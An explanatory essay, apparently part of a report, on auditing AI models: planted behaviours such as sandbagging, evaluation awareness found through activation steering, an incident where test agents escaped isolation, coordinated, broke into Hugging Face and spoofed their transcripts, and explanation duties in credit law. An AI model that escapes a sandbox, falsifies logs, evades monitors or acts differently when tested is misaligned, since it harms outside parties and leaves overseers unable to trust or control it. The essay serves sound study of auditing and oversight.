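All these comparisons depend on faults that researchers planted by training a model on a narrow subject. Such training can leave an artificial trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studied 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven original models. Some of the 33 had learned false facts, for example, and others gave bad medical advice. If the average activation reveals the subject of the training, an internal tool can succeed without detecting the behaviour itself.

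In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. They found that this biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made the internal tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. Experiments that skip this step probably overstate how well internal tools would work on a real fault.

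Karvonen and colleagues give a similar reason why their results differ from those on planted behaviours. With a planted behaviour, a good strategy is to look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The causes of natural behaviours are usually in the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma, so they don't stand out from everything else the model has read.

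They also reconsidered four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone, which is another instance of the elicitation confounder. The tool can still be useful, because Opus might suggest several plausible causes and an auditor would benefit from evidence that favours one of them.

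Their own test has the opposite bias. It includes only behaviours whose cause an auditor can find by changing the prompt, without internal tools. It can't show how well those tools would work when no prompt change reveals the cause, for instance in determining whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, without saying so.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, not what it believes. A model trained to give wrong answers unless it sees a password may have learned a reflex, with little or no intention to deceive. A deception probe might miss this reflex but still detect a model that was deliberately misleading its testers. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that their own models had no need to reason about whether to sandbag. A model that planned its sandbagging might reveal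 the plan in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models. In AuditBench, too, the training method often mattered more than the choice of tool. *How to train your model organism* proposes testing whether these models' activations and chains of thought look natural before using the models to judge a tool. Pando's trained explanations allow a cleaner comparison but are less natural.

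Assuming that planted behaviours favour one side won't correct for all of this, because the effect depends on how the behaviour was planted. Narrow training tends to help internal tools, training on documents helped one black-box tool a great deal, and training a model to imitate a weaker one made questioning almost completely ineffective. Auditors should be most wary of results that rest on a single way of planting the behaviour.

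The loan model's auditor can rely less on other people's experiments by running her own test. She could ask a colleague to plant a rule about former employees of the rival bank in several copies of the loan model, using different training methods, and to give other copies harmless quirks. She would then try each tool without knowing which copy was which, and count both the rules it found and the false alarms. If a tool misses most of the planted rules, she can't take reassurance from its finding no such rule in the original model. If it finds them all, she has some reason to use it, though a rule the model picked up from years of real lending decisions could still be harder to find.

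## Approving a release and investigating an incident

In the auditing experiments, the researchers knew what they had hidden, so they could check whether an investigator had found it. A company deciding whether to release a model and a team investigating why a model caused harm have no such answer to check against. The company can design its own tests, though the model may recognise them as tests, while the incident team has to rely on whatever records survive.

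### What Anthropic learned from activations

Anthropic publishes a *system card* for each major model, describing the tests it ran before release. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. In later cards, Anthropic has used behavioural tests to support conclusions about how well a model behaves, and the model's activations to help investigate why it behaves that way.

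Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 drew conclusions from both behavioural tests and interpretability. Based on the behavioural tests, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, the model had not simply misunderstood its limits, and explaining them more clearly may not fix the problem. As with a probe, though, the analyses don't show that this awareness influences the model's actions.

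For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, lists features including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features mattered causally.

Anthropic could answer other questions about the same model without internal evidence. For example, it tested whether Mythos Preview rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Comparing the ratings was enough because the question was only whether the label changed them.

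### Good behaviour that depends on being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose the loan model treats applicants fairly when an application looks like an auditor's synthetic example, and less fairly when it looks real. The bank would get excellent test results and release an unfair model, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the unfairness.

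Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. But counting these remarks underestimates how aware models are of being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 found that the model had significant awareness of being tested or graded but did not always state it.

Anthropic included evaluation awareness in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. To test whether it improved the model's behaviour, researchers weakened it inside the model:

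1. Find patterns in the activations that represent the idea of being in a test.
2. Run the behavioural tests normally and record how often the model misbehaves.
3. Run the tests again while steering the activations away from those patterns.
4. Compare the two results.

Anthropic, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, found that weakening the patterns modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator and with attempts at misuse. It had limited effects on the other evaluations.

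Anthropic offered two interpretations. One is that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it suspects a test, so it may be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than the evaluations suggest. The other is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for dangerous information with an implausible cover story looks like both a test and a real attempt at misuse. If the model becomes suspicious in both cases, weakening the suspicion removes a protection that the model would also have in ordinary use.

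thezvi remarks that it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. One approach would be to measure the same patterns on genuine misuse attempts. If they are as strong there as in the tests, the second interpretation looks better. If they are much weaker, users who intend harm will meet a less cautious model than the testers did.

Steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that steering may work less well on unfamiliar inputs, and recommends evaluating it on diverse benchmarks. Comparing it with steering in random directions would also help. Suppose misuse rises from 4 to 7 per cent when researchers weaken the test-related patterns, and from 4 to 6 per cent when they steer equally hard in random directions. Only one percentage point of the increase would then be specific to evaluation awareness.

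The intervention may also have been incomplete. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering reduced Opus 4.6's stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness. The measured increase in misbehaviour could be too small because some awareness remained, or too large because steering did other damage, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how the model would behave if it never suspected a test.

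Internal evidence changed one of Anthropic's judgments here, leading the company to qualify its behavioural results with a warning that misuse might be more likely in practice, but it still released the model. According to thezvi, one team's capability evaluations go to a second team for criticism and then to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, with third parties also involved, before the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides. An outsider can't tell how much the steering result influenced his decision.

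Anthropic kept using the method. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how the company looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's activations and then tested the effect of suppressing it. kingjinsight's summary of the Opus 4.7 card reports that suppressing it made that model more deceptive. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7. These experiments helped the company understand its test results, but the internal evidence did not stop a release.

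OpenAI has relied more on what its models write. It measures how often GPT-6 Astra reasons about being graded, but it checks only the chain of thought. This measure would miss the unspoken awareness that Anthropic looks for in activations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent (a running copy of a model that can issue commands and act on the results) had to attack a target program through a specified vulnerability. It had to prove its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but many of them found a way to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

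OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI (2026) says the security company CrowdStrike helped it check what the agents had done on the affected networks. As part of the investigation, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour.

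METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and unedited chains of thought. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The evidence for the two reports' main findings varies in strength.

| Finding | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
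|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI's reconstruction of their actions | Small for the main events |
| About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Messages matched to transcripts | Slightly less than 10 per cent of the agents' board activity is missing |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Their reasoning text | METR checked this question on only 10 to 30 transcripts |
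| Most agents that joined wanted information about the scoring program | An AI model's labels for 100 agents' reasoning | Nobody inspected the labels in detail |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | AI searches of the reasoning text | Agents may not have written down such intentions |
| Rewards in training encouraged this kind of behaviour | Examples of rewarded cheating, and rates that rose during training | Other causes may have contributed |

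### Records that the agents tried to falsify

These agents were trying to alter their logs, which investigators usually treat as fixed evidence. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record.

Some succeeded on a small scale. An agent could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases it found were obvious tests, though it acknowledged it might have missed subtler ones.

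OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

To check how complete its evidence was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its collection produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. Some of their actions were still missing, partly because computer resets had wiped short stretches of the transcripts. These gaps could matter a great deal to an account of what one agent did, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that hundreds of agents cooperated.

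### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report similarly describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, however, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

METR asked AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The labels included access to the scoring program or information about it for 97 agents, and task solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. The labelling agents also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scoring program for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

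The sequence of events supports METR's interpretation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held back because they thought the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags would probably have passed. But because the agents believed the check existed, learning about the scorer was more useful to them than finding another copy of an answer.

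But the labels remain uncertain. METR considered the two main motives hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution or for clues about scoring. Many agents had no clear plan and only hoped to find something useful. Their written reasons may also be incomplete, as the hint tests suggest. An agent that joined because hundreds of others had joined might still give the scorer as its reason.

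The best way to settle the question would be to rerun some agents from the moment before they joined and tell them that the scorer checks only the flag. Their belief about the scorer would be a likely cause if they stopped joining, but investigators would need another explanation if they joined just as often. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

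Neither investigation used activations to explain the agents' motives. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs, while METR worked from messages and transcripts. Investigators might still be able to analyse the activations, because OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage. Running a complete transcript through the same weights would reproduce the activations very closely, even if nobody recorded them. Investigators could then check whether a representation of the scorer was active when an agent decided to join, and whether changing it altered the decision. The falsified outputs need not prevent this, since the agents had read the same falsified text, but missing passages would be a bigger problem.

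### Knowledge, concealment and training

Some questions could be answered from what the agents wrote, without internal analysis. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others recognised that their actions were out of scope and sometimes questioned whether they were ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. Anthropic used activations to argue that Mythos 5 knew its actions were transgressive, whereas METR could quote text in which the Hugging Face agents acknowledged this.

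It is harder to establish that the agents were not hiding from people. METR's searches found frequent plans to evade automated checks but only rare and weak signs of plans to evade human detection. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. The agents' openness about cheating in their reasoning text makes it more believable that they were not hiding from people, but it does not rule out intentions they never expressed.

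Another weakness of the searches was that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but warned that it might have missed lies. Human readers could check only a fraction of the material because a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens.

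OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. It found that models had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting their computer environment, and that both this kind of probing and serious unauthorised communication increased over one training run that contributed to the main model. Those rewards are therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without them to measure their effect.

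The difficulty of the tasks also seems to have mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. Agents probably spend longer on hard tasks, so the ratio alone can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time.

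OpenAI built a new test of the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software it uses for released products reduced this tendency by more than a factor of 100. This result is useful for prevention even though it doesn't explain the mechanism.

### Warnings in the text

Part of the failure came from not reading or acting on existing evidence. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

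OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, but it is believable because the agents discussed their plans so openly. OpenAI now aims to monitor a model's reasoning and actions in all work where it can use tools. That would be effective in another incident like this one, but less so with a model that writes down less of its reasoning, as OpenAI's own tests suggest Astra does.

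### What auditors can see

With black-box access, an auditor can show that a model misbehaves, measure how often, and test which changes to the input affect the misbehaviour. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them use gradients to search for harmful inputs, intervene on activations and fine-tune the model. They also called for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

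METR's investigation shows why that last kind of access matters. METR had less than black-box access to the main model, because it could not send the model any prompts. But it could read unedited chains of thought and the agents' messages, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. An auditor who could only question the model afterwards would have struggled to discover what 1,200 agents had said to one another in July.

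OpenAI still decided what METR could see, because METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts chosen for signs of the intrusion, which could have given a distorted view of agents on the message board in general. It later added a broader set of 1,196, chosen because an agent had interacted with the board. METR verified that these covered most of the relevant activity, and substantially revised its findings.

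OpenAI also agreed the scope with METR and could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 quotations from chains of thought. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the second question would require experiments on the model. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to invite investigators again had affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing.

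A regulator with legal powers depends less on the company's goodwill. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including access to source code. This provision seems broad enough to cover work on weights and activations, though it does not name them.

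In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work within the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same. If these evaluators can choose their own data, run experiments on the weights and publish without the company's approval, they could investigate questions that METR could not.

### Whether release decisions should rely on interpretability

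In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued for much greater use of internal evidence. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it to check their models independently of safety training. He expected these scans to become an important part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

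Hendrycks and Hiscott rejected this programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work had produced few practical results, and that a large model may be too complex to reduce to a short description of its mechanisms. They preferred to start by studying and controlling broad patterns across many activations that represent concepts such as honesty, much as a meteorologist predicts a storm without following individual molecules.

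Their criticism therefore applies more to circuits than to internal evidence in general. For the experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers needed only a representation they could weaken, not a complete account of how the model recognises a test. It is harder to decide how much to trust such methods. Barez and colleagues think it remains unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

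In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that either interpretability or behavioural testing would become reliable enough to rule out deception in very capable systems. He still considered interpretability worth using as one safeguard among several.

An example shows what an imperfect safeguard can contribute. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden objective. An internal scan detects 60 per cent of such objectives and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. After an alarm, the chance of a hidden objective is

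$$\frac{0.10\times0.60}{0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.05}\approx57\%$$

An alarm would justify delaying the release and investigating further. A clean scan lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10 to about 4.5 per cent, which is still a risk that many developers should not accept. Adding a behavioural test that also missed 40 per cent of hidden objectives could lower the risk further. If the two methods failed independently, only 16 per cent of hidden objectives would escape both, but if they failed on the same models, the second test would catch no more than the first. Before relying on the combination, the developer would need to test both methods on the same models with planted objectives and measure how often both miss the same one.

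## Explaining a decision to the person affected and to a supervisor

A developer can rerun the loan model and an incident team can read its logs, but an applicant the bank refused usually has only a letter. She wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she can do about it. A supervisor, the public body that oversees the bank, can demand documents and tests, and cares more about how the bank treats thousands of applicants than about one refusal. An explanation that suits one may therefore be useless to the other.

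### A refused phone contract

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the authoritative interpretation of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

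"Equal weight" is a feature attribution expressed in words. CK could do nothing with it, even though it sounds informative. Anyone who believed the score would have predicted that she would get the contract.

The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a different assessment from the one it described, it had to explain the difference. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated.

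The words "actually applied" in effect legally require an explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires that the reader can understand it. The loan model's own account of the debt-to-income ratio is easy to read, but the bank would take a risk by copying it into the letter, because such accounts can leave out the factor that changed the decision. A circuit diagram might be faithful but too hard for the reader to understand.

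Having an employee sign every refusal the model recommends is unlikely to exempt the bank from the rule on solely automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### "Approved if your income were 4,000 higher"

The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept something much simpler than a formula, namely telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that companies could use such explanations to meet a duty to explain without opening the model. If $x$ is the application, $f$ the model's score and $t$ the pass mark, the method looks for the nearest altered application $x'$ that would pass:

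$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

Suppose for the moment that the bank uses a simple points system. An applicant gets one point for every 1,000 of income, loses one for every 1,000 of debt, gets four for each year in her current job, and loses four if she lives in certain postcodes. The pass mark is 26. Our applicant earns 30,000, owes 12,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in one of those postcodes, so she scores

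$$30-12+8-4=22$$

She would have passed with 4,000 more income, 4,000 less debt, one more year in her job or a different address. Which of these changes is "nearest" depends on the choice of distance $d$, and there is no neutral way to compare 4,000 of income with moving house.

An advantage of a counterfactual is that a single experiment can show it to be false. Someone with access to the model can change the income, run the application again and see whether the decision changes. The bank must have kept the exact application and the version of the model that assessed it. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so the tester should run both versions many times. If the model approves the original in 5 runs out of 100 and the altered one in 95, the statement is sound. If it approves the original in 40 and the altered one in 60, the bank's statement to the applicant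 was much firmer than the evidence supports.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice, because it holds everything else fixed. If the applicant changes jobs to earn 34,000, she loses the eight points for her two years of service. Her new score is 34 − 12 + 0 − 4 = 18, which is worse than before.

One counterfactual probably won't meet the duty either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as showing which personal data the company used and how. A statement about income leaves out debts, employment and address. A list of the data with a counterfactual for each would do better and still fit in a letter. An attribution might also help if the bank explained what its numbers meant, but CK's experience shows how little a weighting alone can convey.

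The judgment leaves more room for mechanistic evidence in a dispute. A court-appointed expert in Austria had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this. The Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give CK all of this. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy or protecting other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was incompatible with this. A judge could therefore examine an internal analysis of the loan model that the applicant would not understand.

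### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system transparent enough for its user, here the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions, including any information that helps the bank explain the output. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a supplier could provide attributions, counterfactuals or something else. The bank can test an explanation by altering some of the applications it has received and checking whether the explanation predicts the result.

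Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if the bank relied on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly and adversely affects the applicant, she can ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a person made the decision with the model's help and the GDPR right doesn't apply. A counterfactual explanation doesn't describe the model's role and a mechanistic one leaves out what the employee did, so the bank would have to report what the model recommended, what the employee considered and which facts decided the matter. The bank's own records could contradict that account, for instance if they show that the employee approved 300 refusals in an hour.

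The applicant may have to wait for these rights. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment, so Article 13 doesn't yet bind the supplier. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a different chapter, and most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them appear to have been postponed too.

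### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and they must include every principal factor, even one whose connection with repaying a loan is not obvious. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

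This comes close to requiring a feature attribution. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The table shows both comparisons for our applicant, using invented averages.

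| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 31 | 1 | 36 | 6 |
| Debts | −12 | −10 | 2 | −9 | 3 |
| Years in job | 8 | 6 | None | 10 | 2 |
| Postcode | −4 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

If the bank lists three reasons, the first comparison gives postcode, debts and income, in that order, and the second gives income, debts and years in her job. So postcode is either her main reason or missing from the letter, depending on which accepted method the bank uses.

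A counterfactual about income would give her more detail about that factor than the regulation requires, but it could leave out a principal reason. The regulation doesn't require an explanation of the model's mechanism. To show that the letter is wrong, she would need evidence that the model never used a listed factor, or that an omitted factor mattered more. A language model doesn't assign points that can be compared, so the bank would need an attribution method, and different methods often rank the same inputs differently.

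The bank's duty to give the applicant reasons rests on the statute and the regulation, so recent changes to federal guidance don't remove it. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, along with several other documents on model risk, when new joint guidance replaced them. The change affects what examiners consult when they visit the bank.

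### What financial supervisors ask for

Three federal agencies issued the new joint guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), on 17 April. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models other than generative and agentic ones, which it excludes because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Anyone can read the bank's points system. If the bank replaced it with a language model that writes out a decision, almost nobody could read the new model, and the guidance would not cover it. The agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies also plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

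Even within its scope, the guidance is not binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

For the models it covers, the guidance treats explanation as one part of validation. Banks should assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. If evaluating the theory behind a model isn't practical, they can use "interpretability measures" or benchmark the model against others. An attribution or a mechanism could presumably count as one of these measures. A validator would learn little about the design from a few counterfactuals, but she could use thousands of them to test whether the model relies mainly on income.

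The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed. To challenge an explanation, an expert should predict what it implies for applications that its writers have not examined, then run those applications through the model. This could be difficult with a model bought from a supplier, who may withhold the code and data, but the expert can still test the model's behaviour and compare its predictions with actual repayments.

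Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) reproduces an announcement from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global association of securities regulators. The announced toolkit covers generative and agentic AI as well as older machine learning. It concerns capital markets, so it would apply to a language model that helps the bank recommend investments but not to the bank's loan model.

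The toolkit isn't binding either. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes its questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, and the ways it suggests to get answers, such as inspections and requests for documents. Mondaq quotes the toolkit's warning that systems which are hard to interpret may make it harder to "diagnose the root causes of incidents". This supports the case for better explanations, but not for any particular method. A firm that explains an incident should be able to recreate the conditions, remove the supposed cause and show that the failure stops. If the failure continues, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

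Regulators also have reason to be wary of the methods themselves. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, lists inaccuracy, instability and susceptibility to misleading explanations among the limitations of current techniques.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2025) report experiments that apply mechanistic interpretability to trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and hallucination (confident but false statements by a model). They believe theirs is the first such application in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* had applied it to fair-lending questions the year before. They acknowledge that finance has not yet widely adopted the approach. In October, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*,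 introduced a podcast in which the pair discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

Monitoring is a sensible use for interpretability. A signal from the activations can prompt someone to examine a batch of decisions, and it needn't be right every time. Tatsat and Shater make the much stronger claim that advanced interpretability tools can ensure that AI systems stay ethical and comply with financial regulation. A supervisor shouldn't accept that claim without the usual checks on a mechanistic explanation.

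### The bank chooses the explanation

A developer debugging her own model wants the explanation to be right, but a bank explaining a refusal may also want to avoid a complaint, protect its methods or hide an embarrassing factor. In the example, postcode could be a way of treating ethnic groups differently, and a letter that names it might lead to a discrimination claim. The bank can write about income instead without saying anything false.

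Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations are unsuitable when the explaining party and the recipient have opposing interests. The explaining party chooses the method, its settings and the baseline, and for a complicated model several different explanations will be defensible. An applicant can't tell whether a bank picked the most informative explanation or the most convenient one, because she has neither the model nor other people's applications. This can happen without anyone manipulating the explanation, since a bank that tries three methods and keeps the one its lawyers like best may believe it has acted properly.

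A dishonest bank could go further by building a model to fool LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a model can detect the artificial inputs these methods use and treat them fairly, while still using race on real applications. The attribution will then point to harmless factors. An auditor who used only realistic applications would have a better chance of catching this.

Mechanistic explanations are subject to the same conflict of interest. Several circuits may fit the same behaviour, so a bank can still choose to publish one that doesn't include religion. That circuit is even harder for an applicant to check than an attribution, since almost nobody outside the bank has the skills or the access.

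An authority can do the checking for her. Suppose it picks 200 counterfactuals at random from the bank's letters, runs the altered applications on the stored model and finds that all 200 change the decision as the bank claimed. If a share $p$ of all the bank's counterfactuals were false, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{200}$, which is below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 1.5 per cent. The authority can therefore be fairly confident that few of the letters are false. But every letter about income could be true even if postcode decided many of the cases, so the authority also has to change details in the applications that the letters don't mention, starting with those the bank would least like to disclose.

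### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that important decisions about people should come from models that a person can read directly. This would remove the need for most of these checks. The points system is one such model. The applicant can use its four rules to recalculate her score, see every counterfactual at once and notice the postcode penalty. The model may still be unfair, but any unfairness is visible in its rules. The bank also no longer has a choice of explanations, because the model itself is the explanation.

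Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that for tables of meaningful facts there is often little or no difference. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. She also cites a 2018 competition, organised with the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants were supposed to build a black-box model of loan repayment and explain it. Her team instead entered a readable model, which was about as accurate as the black boxes.

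She also has a general reason to expect such results. When outcomes depend partly on luck, as repayment does, many different models will predict them about equally well. The larger that group of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The only way to find out for a particular dataset is to search, which can be laborious, but the bank should at least try before it claims that it needs an opaque model. The American guidance already suggests benchmarking against other models, which would provide the comparison.

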